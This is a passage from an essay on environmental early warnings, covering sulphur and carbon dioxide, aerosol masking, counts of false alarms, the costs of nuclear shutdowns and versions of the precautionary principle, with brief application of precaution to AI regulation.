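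Sulphur emissions eventually fell steeply. The European Environment Agency's *European Union emission inventory report 1990‑2024* (2026) shows a 95 percent drop in sulphur oxides between 1990 and 2024. The British government's *Emissions of air pollutants in the UK* (2024) shows a 98 percent drop between 1970 and 2022. But British sulphur emissions from coal in the energy sector fell by only 9 percent between 1970 and 1991, so Norwegian anglers would have benefited little from British cuts in the first twelve years of the convention.

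The treaty was only one cause of the reductions. Power companies fitted equipment that removed sulphur from their exhaust gases, and natural gas from the North Sea and Russia replaced much coal and oil. In eastern Europe, the big reductions came only after the communist governments fell and much heavy industry closed. Still, acid rain shows that governments can act on a distant harm once measurements connect it to particular countries. Lakes recovered more slowly than the air because the soil around them had lost minerals that neutralise acid.

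### Why carbon dioxide gave no local warning

Sulphur is an impurity in coal, so a power station can remove it and still sell almost as much electricity, whereas carbon is the fuel itself. Completely burning a tonne of coal that is 70 percent carbon and 2 percent sulphur produces about 40 kilograms of sulphur dioxide and nearly 2.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Engineers can capture and bury carbon dioxide, but the equipment has to remove far more gas and uses much more energy than sulphur equipment does, and few power stations have carbon capture.

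Some methods of controlling smoke and sulphur dioxide add a little carbon dioxide. Burning soot completely turns its carbon into carbon dioxide. The usual equipment for removing sulphur dioxide passes the exhaust through wet limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide as it reacts, and the equipment also uses some of the station's power. An engineer could therefore eliminate smoke and sulphur pollution without making any progress on carbon dioxide.

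| | Smoke | Sulphur dioxide | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Near the source | Near the source, and up to hundreds of miles away | Worldwide |
| Time in the air | Days | Days | Much of it stays for centuries |
| Remedy while still burning coal | Cleaner burning | Low-sulphur coal or exhaust treatment | Capture and burial |

People could not see or smell the carbon dioxide from a chimney, and at street level it did not harm them. People in a closed bedroom often breathe more than twice the outdoor concentration without noticing. So carbon dioxide never caused a smog over a city or filled a hospital ward with patients.

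Carbon dioxide is also a stock pollutant. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of what people emit each year, and the rest stays in the air. If all the world's power stations halved their sulphur emissions, the air would contain much less sulphur within weeks. Halving carbon dioxide emissions would probably soon stop the concentration from rising for a while, but most of what had already built up would remain. By the time anybody could feel the harm, it would be too late to prevent much of it.

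### The warnings came from calculations

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first detailed estimate of how much carbon dioxide would warm the world in 1896. He calculated that doubling the amount in the air would raise temperatures by about 5 or 6 °C, higher than the 2.5 to 4 °C that climate scientists now consider likely. He later wrote that industry might change the atmosphere noticeably within a few centuries, but this was hardly a warning, because he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

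Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, argued in 1938 that burning fuel was already warming the world. He estimated that it had added 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years, enough to raise temperatures by 0.003 °C a year. Records from 200 weather stations showed a rise of about 0.005 °C a year. Other scientists doubted the old carbon dioxide measurements he used and his explanation for the warming. He too expected mostly good results, including better harvests in the north and protection from another ice age.

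More reliable measurements settled whether carbon dioxide was building up in the atmosphere. Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography began measuring it at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in March 1958, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026). The concentration was then about 315 parts per million, compared with about 280 before industrialization. Within a few years he could show that it was rising each year. In May 2026, the month when it usually peaks, the average reached 432.00 parts per million, more than 50% above the pre-industrial level (UC San Diego, *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*, 2026).

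By the late 1970s scientists, including some at the oil company Exxon, had usable projections of how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, which measurements of the gas alone could not show. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent were accurate, depending on the test. On average they predicted 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, about the same as projections by academic and government scientists.

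ExxonMobil disputes the conclusion that it knew about climate change and misled the public. The comparison weakens any claim that the science was too poor to use, because the company's own scientists were producing good projections while its executives and advertisements stressed the uncertainty. But the accuracy of a forecast is much easier to judge afterwards. Unlike DuPont's test results on PFAS, which outsiders could not see, the missed climate warning was mostly public, because anybody could have read much the same projections in scientific journals.

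### How sulphur hid some of the warming

Sulphate particles reflect sunlight and also make clouds brighter by giving water vapour more particles to condense on. Burning coal therefore cooled the planet through sulphate while warming it through carbon dioxide. The cooling hides some of the warming, an effect scientists call *aerosol masking* (aerosols are tiny particles or droplets in the air). Rain washes the particles out within days or weeks, so the cooling lasts only as long as people keep emitting them. When a country cleans its air, it loses the cooling almost at once, but the carbon dioxide remains.

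The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that greenhouse gases had warmed the world by 1.0 to 2.0 °C since the late nineteenth century, while other human influences, chiefly aerosols, had cooled it by 0 to 0.8 °C. The cooling estimate is so wide because nobody measured the clouds of 1850, and scientists find it hard to separate pollution's effect on a cloud from everything else that changes it.

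Two recent clean-ups have served as large, unplanned experiments. Samset and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration in global warming*, used eight climate models to study a cut of about 75 percent in East Asia's sulphur emissions. They found that the cut had raised global temperature by 0.07 ± 0.05 °C. The second experiment began in January 2020, when new rules cut the permitted sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5 percent to 0.5 percent.

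Scientists disagree about how much warming the cleaner ship fuel has caused. *Has Reducing Ship Emissions Brought Forward Global Warming?* (Gettelman et al., 2024) estimated that the fuel let in an extra 0.12 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the planet. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen et al., 2025) put the figure at about 0.5 watts. The higher estimate would help to explain the record heat of 2023 and 2024, but many climate scientists think it is too high and give more weight to El Niño and natural changes in clouds.

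The disagreement also affects forecasts. Suppose, using invented round numbers, that greenhouse gases add 4 watts per square metre and aerosols take away 1, leaving 3 to cause the measured warming. If aerosols really take away 2, only 2 are left to cause the same warming. Ignoring the slow response of the oceans, each watt must then have caused one and a half times as much warming, and future carbon dioxide would cause correspondingly more.

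The clean-up was still worth doing, because the particles kill people. But for decades they partly masked the warming caused by carbon dioxide, so anyone judging the danger of carbon dioxide from temperatures alone would have underestimated it.

### Do countries clean up as they get richer?

Some economists saw a more hopeful pattern in air pollution. It rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to demand cleaner air and pay for it. Plotted against income, this makes an upside-down U, which economists call the *environmental Kuznets curve*. Grossman and Krueger (1995), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, looked at air and river pollution in many countries and found that most kinds began to fall before income reached $8,000 a head, in 1985 dollars. They did not think the fall was automatic, and credited much of it to stricter rules.

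Carbon dioxide fit the pattern of emissions rising and then falling with income much less well. Holtz-Eakin and Selden (1995) estimated in *Stoking the fires?* that emissions per person would start to fall only when income reached about $35,000 per person, far more than most of the world earned. They expected total emissions to keep growing because most people lived in countries where emissions per person were still rising with income.

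Critics have found the curve unreliable even for local pollutants. Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, found with corrected and extended data that the curve's shape changed with small changes in method. Stern and Common (2001), in *Is There an Environmental Kuznets Curve for Sulfur?*, put the turning point near $9,000 using rich countries alone, but above $100,000 when they included the rest of the world. A rich country can also look cleaner because it now imports goods made in factories abroad. It seems safer to say that rich countries have often cut local pollution than to say that growth will cut it automatically.

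The explanation that best fits the coal story is about who pays for the cleanup and who benefits. Arrow and colleagues (1995) argued in *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment* that the curve applied to pollutants that do local, short-term harm, but not to pollutants such as carbon dioxide, whose harm is spread out and delayed. Londoners paid to replace their fireplaces and breathed the cleaner air themselves. A country that produces 1 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions pays the whole cost of cutting its share but gets only a small part of the benefit, and much of the benefit goes to people who are not yet born.

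Sulphur is an intermediate case, because it harmed both the countries that emitted it and others. In 1977 an editorial in Nature described acid rain as a million-dollar problem with a billion-dollar solution, since cleaning power station exhaust cost far more than the fish were worth. Erik Lykke of Norway's environment ministry replied that this ignored the damage sulphur did in the countries that emitted it. A 1981 OECD study largely supported him, finding that the fish were worth little in economic terms but that the damage to buildings and materials was comparable to the cost of cutting emissions. Semb thinks that British politics changed only when people saw that acid rain also did damage closer to home.

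The same reasoning suggests that carbon dioxide emissions fall fastest where cutting them also brings a local or immediate benefit. Britain's emissions have roughly halved since 1990, partly because gas was cheaper than coal and because stricter sulphur rules made old coal plants expensive to keep open. Its last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024, which ended the smoke, sulphur and carbon dioxide from coal power at the same time.

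## How often were early warnings wrong, and what did acting on them cost?

Lead, mercury, PFAS, sulphur and carbon dioxide all turned out to be real hazards, but some other warnings have been mistaken. The best-known count of false alarms found only four clear ones among 88 alleged cases. That result is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly overreact, but it doesn't give the chance that a new warning is wrong.

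### The "Late lessons" reports

Much of the evidence comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, two collections of case histories published by the European Environment Agency. The first, from 2001, covered fourteen hazards, including asbestos, X-rays, benzene, overfishing and the gases that damage the ozone layer. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were by then understood well enough to judge how governments had dealt with them. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did about it, what their action or inaction cost and who paid, and what later decision-makers could learn.

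Asbestos is a typical case. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that jagged asbestos dust injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there.

The editors drew twelve lessons from such cases. Several are about finding harm sooner, for example by monitoring health and the environment over the long term, checking how a product behaves in real conditions, and using the knowledge of lay people as well as specialists. Others are recommendations that governments compare alternatives, keep regulators independent, and act when there are "reasonable grounds for concern". The European Environment Agency also accepted that too much precaution can deprive a society of innovations and lines of research.

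The editors of the second volume, published in 2013, chose topics with advice from the European Environment Agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health scientists. They gave authors seven questions and had outside experts review the chapters. New cases included leaded petrol, Minamata, tobacco smoke and DDT, and technologies whose risks were still disputed, such as mobile phones. For the older health hazards, the agency concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive.

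Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had discovered the ozone hole. This made them well informed, but they were often writing about their own warnings that had come true. The editors disclosed this and asked them to be as objective as possible.

All fourteen cases in the first volume were missed warnings. The editors also looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to submit some. One suggestion was a report by the American Council on Science and Health, later titled *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). The editors offered to print its strongest half-dozen cases, but the people who had recommended it did not take up the offer. Other suggestions were the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the "millennium bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January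 2000.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, from the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had described as regulatory overreaction. Most came from a few publications, several of them written by people hostile to environmental regulation.

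A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The term comes from a scale used by climate scientists, on which "high confidence" begins at 67 percent. For each case, the researchers first consulted reviews by international bodies, then reviews by national bodies, and then the journals.

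Adding up the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury still out | Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | No government measure followed | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | Critics considered one harm and left out others | 7 | Nuclear power |
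| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | Regulated, and very probably harmless | 4 | Saccharin |

The 28 real risks are the most damaging result for the critics. Their examples of regulators panicking over nothing included acid rain, the thinning of the ozone layer, global warming, PCBs, passive smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and mercury in fish.

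Swine flu was the costliest false alarm for which Hansen and Tickner found good figures. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new influenza virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford obtained $135 million to make vaccine for every American. One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic looked more likely, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, stopped the programme. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The programme cost more than $120 million, and later lawsuits probably cost another $100 million.

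The other three did less visible damage. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest again. The fungus came back but did much less harm, probably because of the weather. In 1977 the United States required cancer warnings on products containing saccharin, a sweetener that gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later concluded that it does not seem to do so in people.

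The fourth was the irradiation of food to kill bacteria and insects. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies seemed to show harm, and approved no new uses until the 1980s. Consumers may have lost more from this than Hansen and Tickner suggest. They argue that better hygiene could have the same effect, but they also cite an estimate that food poisoning was costing the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, so hygiene was evidently not preventing enough illness. Irradiation might have prevented only some of it, but the people who fell ill would not have thought to blame the regulators.

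Hansen and Tickner defend most of these decisions as reasonable at the time, even though the warnings proved false. For example, every earlier new strain of influenza had led to a major epidemic, and nobody in 1977 could have known that saccharin's effect was limited to rats.

### Would other judges have counted four?

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) thought that the test was a good idea badly carried out. He was responding to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox argued that the researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, such as a disputed statistical association or an exposure that regulators had deliberately assumed to be high, and that by such criteria even a hazard that did not exist could pass as real. The researchers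 replied in the same journal and kept their count. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that others might sort the cases differently, and say they made their categories as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the work.

Monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, is an example of Cox's complaint. It is listed as a real risk, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts. But the number of false alarms probably depends more on how the term is defined than on how any one case is classified.

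Hansen and Tickner's count of false alarms leaves out every case in which someone other than a government overreacted. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. Much larger studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classed the scare under "unregulated alarms". But British parents acted on the warning, and vaccination rates fell. The same category includes Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that its maker withdrew in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects that the evidence did not support. American women then went without an approved treatment for thirty years. Both cases would count as false alarms if the definition included any action taken in response to a warning.

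Regulation can also make a false alarm hard to recognise. Once a government bans a substance, few people are exposed to it and companies have less reason to pay for research on it. The United States banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1970 and has never allowed it back, while Europe permits it. Cyclamate is one of the 32 undecided cases and could remain undecided indefinitely. Undecided cases can also turn out to be real hazards. Another of the 32, Teflon, was taken from a list of "unfounded health scares" published in 2004, nearly two decades before the cancer ruling on PFOA.

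Some warnings are right about the hazard but wrong about its size. In 1995 British officials warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk rose from roughly one woman in 7,000 to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and there were an estimated 13,000 extra abortions the following year. Hansen and Tickner correctly list the "oral contraceptive pill scare" as a real risk, but a policymaker who wanted to know whether the warning did more good than harm would need a different classification.

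### The warnings nobody remembers

The *Late lessons* histories mostly start with a disaster and work backwards to the first warning. This method can show whether disasters usually have early warnings, but not how often early warnings prove right, which is what someone who has just received one wants to know. Suppose scientists issue 400 warnings in a decade, and 20 of them are about hazards that later prove serious. A historian who studies only those 20 cases will find a clear early warning every time, but will miss the other 380 and so won't see that only one warning in twenty was right.

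Hindsight makes the problem worse. Lucy Deane's report looks obviously important to anyone who knows what asbestos did, but in 1898 it was one of many complaints about dusty trades. The European Environment Agency sensibly asked for judgements based on "the spirit of the times" and not on hindsight, but that instruction is hard to follow for an author who has spent a career on the hazard.

Starting from critics' lists, as Hansen and Tickner did, creates a different bias. Critics want examples that make a political point, so they pick famous controversies. They are unlikely to list a restriction that an agency quietly dropped after two years when better data came in. A warning may also seem false because people acted on it. The millennium bug caused few serious failures after companies and governments had spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software. Some countries that spent far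 less also had few failures, which suggests that part of the money was wasted. But those countries often relied less on computers, and they could use repairs that software companies had already made for other customers.

We can tell a false alarm from an averted disaster by looking at what happened where nobody acted. Swine flu was clearly a false alarm, because the virus did not return anywhere that winter, even in countries that vaccinated nobody. Forest death, or *Waldsterben*, is less clear. In the early 1980s some scientists feared that much of central Europe's forest would soon die, and German efforts to deal with the problem helped produce the precautionary principle. Large areas of forest did die in the Ore Mountains on the Czech border, where the air was most polluted. But across Europe, the volume of wood in forests kept growing through the 1970s and 1980s, before most of the big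 sulphur cuts. The acid rain warnings were therefore much too pessimistic about most trees, though they were right about the lakes.

### Wildavsky's case against the scares

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the agency's. In *But Is It True?* (1995), he and his students reviewed the evidence in controversies ranging from a 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries to asbestos in schools, toxic waste and climate change. According to a New York Times review, he found that, apart from ozone depletion, claims of imminent catastrophe were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible".

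Wildavsky ended the book by rejecting the precautionary principle. In his earlier work he had argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. A rule that forbids any trial until somebody can guarantee it is harmless stops this learning. It also leaves in place dangers that the new product would have removed. He thought that wealth protects people, because richer societies have better food, housing and medicine, so a regulation that makes people poorer may cause deaths even if it removes a small risk.

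This is a serious argument, and it seems strongest for trace amounts of chemicals, where regulators often extrapolated from rats given enormous doses. It is weaker when mistakes are large, delayed or irreversible. Nobody can learn from small trials of a stock pollutant whose effects appear decades after release, and later evidence has undercut his doubts about global warming. He was partly right about acid rain. A 1996 US government assessment found no known harm to most American forests, but it did find damage to sensitive spruce and fir forests on eastern mountains, which is why Hansen and Tickner classed the risk as real.

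He chose controversies in which he suspected exaggeration, so his method has the same weakness as the agency's histories. Neither his book nor *Late lessons* used a random sample of warnings.

### What closing nuclear plants cost

Critics of precaution often cite nuclear power, which is on the list of 88. They argue that fear of accidents left the United States burning coal and gas instead. Hansen and Tickner reply that American utilities had begun cancelling and delaying reactors well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, largely for financial reasons. The closures after Fukushima are easier to study because they happened suddenly.

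In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Over the next fourteen months Japan took all its reactors out of service. Germany shut eight of its seventeen almost at once and closed the last in 2023. The accident showed that the hazard was real, but the shutdowns show that a precaution can also do harm when the substitute is dangerous.

After the Fukushima accident, Japanese utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions but much less in others, depending on how much each utility had relied on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares these regions over time to see how electricity use and deaths in very cold weather changed as prices rose. It estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280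 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be around 4,600. By comparison, the paper cites 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant, and hardly anyone had died from radiation.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what closing nuclear reactors cost Germany in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power stations to train a machine-learning model that predicted how much each would generate under given conditions, then ran it as if the closed reactors were still operating. They compared the result with what actually happened and found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 version estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year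 and put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with deaths from air pollution still the largest part.

The main objection to both studies is that they may misjudge what would have happened otherwise. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and extended the reactors' lives only in 2010, so some might have closed soon anyway. The phase-out may also have strengthened political support for wind and solar power, which would reduce its long-term cost. In Japan, some reactors needed better protection against earthquakes and tsunamis before anybody could responsibly restart them, so it is fairer to compare the shutdown with quicker inspections, or with helping poor households heat their homes, than with carrying on as before. The death estimates also depend on statistical links between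 price, cold, pollution and mortality, so nobody can identify the individuals who died.

Another objection is that these deaths have to be set against the small chance of a terrible accident. As a rough calculation, suppose that a German accident would cost €200 billion, somewhat more than Japan's official estimate for Fukushima. Preventing one would justify spending €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if the closed reactors would otherwise have had such an accident about once every 25 to 67 years. The world has had two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, eight reactors would have one about every 1,250 years. Two accidents are very little evidence, and one in a densely populated part of Germany could cost far more than €200 billion. But the expected damage would have to be about twenty or more times this estimate before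 closing the reactors early was worth the cost.

### What can one say about the rate?

Of the 88 cases, 64 remain after leaving out the unregulated alarms, the trade-offs and the narrowly defined risks. The share of false alarms among these 64 is 6 percent if all 32 undecided hazards prove real and 56 percent if none does. This range describes only a collection of famous disputes, so it is not a suitable estimate of *p* in the fourth premise of the argument for acting early.

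Hansen and Tickner go further than their evidence when they conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They found few false alarms, but one of their own explanations is that regulators act slowly, face lawsuits when they restrict a product, and try hard to avoid restricting anything harmless. The record of such cautious regulators doesn't predict how many false alarms there would be if governments acted on weaker evidence. Doing so would prevent more harm but also raise more false alarms.

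They also suggest that false alarms tend to be shorter and to affect fewer people than missed warnings. This seems right for swine flu, where the mistake was obvious within a year, and for saccharin, which people could still buy. It is less convincing for cyclamate or Bendectin, which disappeared from American shops for decades, or for reactors that nobody will rebuild.

A better estimate would start with warnings as they appeared and follow them up later. Mazur came closer to this than most in *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had already collected, and judged them a generation later, when more was known. Warnings that reached the press from scientists working conventionally at orthodox institutions proved true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen campaigners. His sample was small and included only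 warnings that had become news, but it suggests that knowing a warning's source can help people judge it before they know the outcome.

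## When is it reasonable to act on weak evidence?

It can be reasonable to act on a warning that is probably false. Most people who insure their houses never have a fire, and few of them think the premiums were a mistake. The decision depends on how bad it would be to act on a false warning or ignore a true one, and on whether we would learn anything by waiting. The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into a rule, but people use the name for several rules, some much easier to defend than others.

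### The weak version and the strong version

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions of it. The most widely quoted is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

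This is the weak version, which rules out one excuse for doing nothing but lets governments use others, such as expense. It doesn't specify how much evidence a government needs before acting, or who has to supply it.

The usual example of the strong version is the *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which thirty-two scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed after a meeting in Racine, Wisconsin. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. SEHN, the network that convened the meeting, explained in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* that those responsible for an activity "must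 vouch for its harmlessness".

Some campaigners have gone further. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that governments should prevent a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto points out that this is a higher standard of proof than a criminal court uses. Blackwelder's rule is close to the Kehoe rule in reverse. New products would stay off the market until somebody proved them harmless, so their opponents could win simply because the evidence was poor, just as manufacturers can under the Kehoe rule.

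The difference would have mattered at the 1925 leaded petrol conference. Under the weak version, officials could not have cited the lack of proof that the exhaust was harmful as a reason to let sales resume, but they would still have had to ask what a ban would cost. Under the strong version, sales would have stayed suspended until Ethyl showed that the exhaust was safe.

### What international law requires

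Courts have accepted the weak version more readily than the strong one. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reviews the decisions. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards treating precaution as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. It also said that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 it told states to apply the same approach to greenhouse gases that harm the sea. The courts of the European Union treat precaution as a general principle of EU law that covers health and consumer safety as well as the environment.

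Other tribunals have been more doubtful. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. It accepted that a precautionary approach might help interpret their treaty, but said this did not reverse the burden of proof. A few treaties do reverse it for particular activities. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would do no harm.

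Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They say that precaution is now a general principle of international law, not only environmental law, and combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats created by private companies as well as by state officials. They also propose making developers prove that their systems are safe before selling them, but concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support.

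The best argument of those who would reverse the burden of proof is that the party creating a danger often holds most of the evidence about it. In 1995 Christopher Weeramantry, a judge of the International Court of Justice, made this argument about French nuclear tests. DuPont's files on PFOA are a good example, since the people drinking the contaminated water could not have proved anything without them.

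The claim that states already have this duty is harder to accept. Some international lawyers think precaution is still a general rule of law only for the environment. Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, finds that even the European Union, despite decades of experience with precaution in environmental policy, has mostly let digital technology advance first and regulated it afterwards. The EU's AI Act bans a few uses and puts few obligations on low-risk ones. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes this as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality.

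Precaution has a stronger legal basis when a government uses it to defend a measure. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may base a health measure on a respected minority opinion among scientists. A government that restricted an AI product on disputed evidence could make a similar argument if a trading partner complained.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has few objections to the weak version of the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), he criticized the strong version, which he called "literally paralyzing". Every available action creates some risk, and so does inaction, so a rule against creating risks without proof of safety forbids every option.

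A regulator who holds back a new medicine until the company proves it harmless will protect some patients from side effects, but others may die of the disease it would have treated. If the company has to prove that the medicine is safe, someone could equally ask the regulator to prove that the delay is safe, and neither can do it. The German reactor closures raised the same difficulty, because the extra coal smoke killed people too.

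Sunstein also tried to explain why the principle still seems to give clear advice. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* summarises one of his answers, loss aversion. People dislike losing something more than they like gaining it, so they notice what a new product might take away and overlook the benefits that a restriction would prevent.

The Wingspread statement offers a partial answer, since it also says that decision-makers must examine all the alternatives, including no action. But it gives them no way to choose when every alternative could hurt somebody.

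In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein accepted precaution against potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, despite his earlier objection to precaution. He called this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. Druzin and colleagues use it against critics of AI regulation who cite that objection. Sunstein also wanted regulators to choose the least costly means, so the principle supports some regulation of AI but not every proposal for it.

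### Two replies from philosophers

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner tried to say exactly when extreme caution makes sense. He started from *maximin*, the rule that people should choose the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Someone who always followed maximin would never cross a road to buy an ice cream, because a car might kill them. Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet three conditions he took from the philosopher John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in outcomes that they can hardly accept. He added that the outcomes have to be realistic, so that nobody can block a project by imagining an absurd disaster.

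Leaded petrol in 1925 meets these conditions fairly well. Nobody could say how likely exhaust was to poison the public, but doctors knew that lead accumulated in the body. Using the fuel risked the health of a whole population for the possibility of somewhat better engines.

AI meets Gardiner's conditions less clearly. Druzin and colleagues would say that the probabilities are unknown and that extinction is unacceptable, and both seem right. But the condition about gains is harder to meet, because people hope that AI will help to cure diseases, and someone dying of one would care a great deal about losing that chance. Gardiner's rule is easier to apply to an AI product whose users could manage nearly as well with an older one.

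Daniel Steel answers Sunstein more directly in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). He argues that people must specify the harm, the strength of evidence required and the precaution they recommend before they can apply the principle. The precaution must then be proportional, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle, with the same standard of evidence, does not also count against it. Efficiency means preferring, among consistent precautions, the one that costs less and has fewer side effects.

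Suppose a government prohibits any method of generating power that could plausibly kill thousands of people. That rule would close nuclear plants, but it would also prohibit the coal plants that replace them, so the government could not consistently close the reactors unless something safer was available. A similar rule against fuels that could plausibly poison people could consistently keep lead out of petrol, because there was no comparable evidence that engines without lead would poison anyone.

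In the same way, if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify banning an AI system, the same standard also counts against the ban, because a ban might hand the technology to a more reckless developer. People who want the ban must either show that the ban's dangers are less plausible than the system's or choose a narrower measure. Steel's test therefore avoids paralysis but leaves a lot to argue about, since someone who already wants a particular answer can often find a standard of evidence that produces it.

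### An illustration with invented numbers

When people can at least guess at the probabilities, they can work out what a warning should change. Suppose that 5 percent of new products of some kind have a serious hidden hazard. A warning sign appears in 60 percent of the hazardous products and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 products, 50 are hazardous and 30 of those show the sign. Another 95 of the 950 safe ones show it too. Only 30 of the 125 warnings are true, so the chance that a product with the sign is hazardous is

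(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

Now suppose that deploying the product widely brings a benefit of 1 and causes a loss of 10 if the hazard is real. If *p* is the probability of the hazard, wide deployment is worth 1 − 10*p* on average, which is positive only when *p* is below 10 percent. This value falls from 0.5 before the warning to −1.4 after it, so the warning reverses the decision even though 76 percent of such warnings are false.

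How strong does the evidence have to be? Kaivanto takes an answer from *signal detection theory*, a method for setting the threshold at which a detector should raise an alarm. One should block the product if the evidence is more likely to appear with a real hazard than without one by at least this factor:

(chance it is safe / chance it is hazardous) × (cost of wrongly blocking it / cost of wrongly allowing it).

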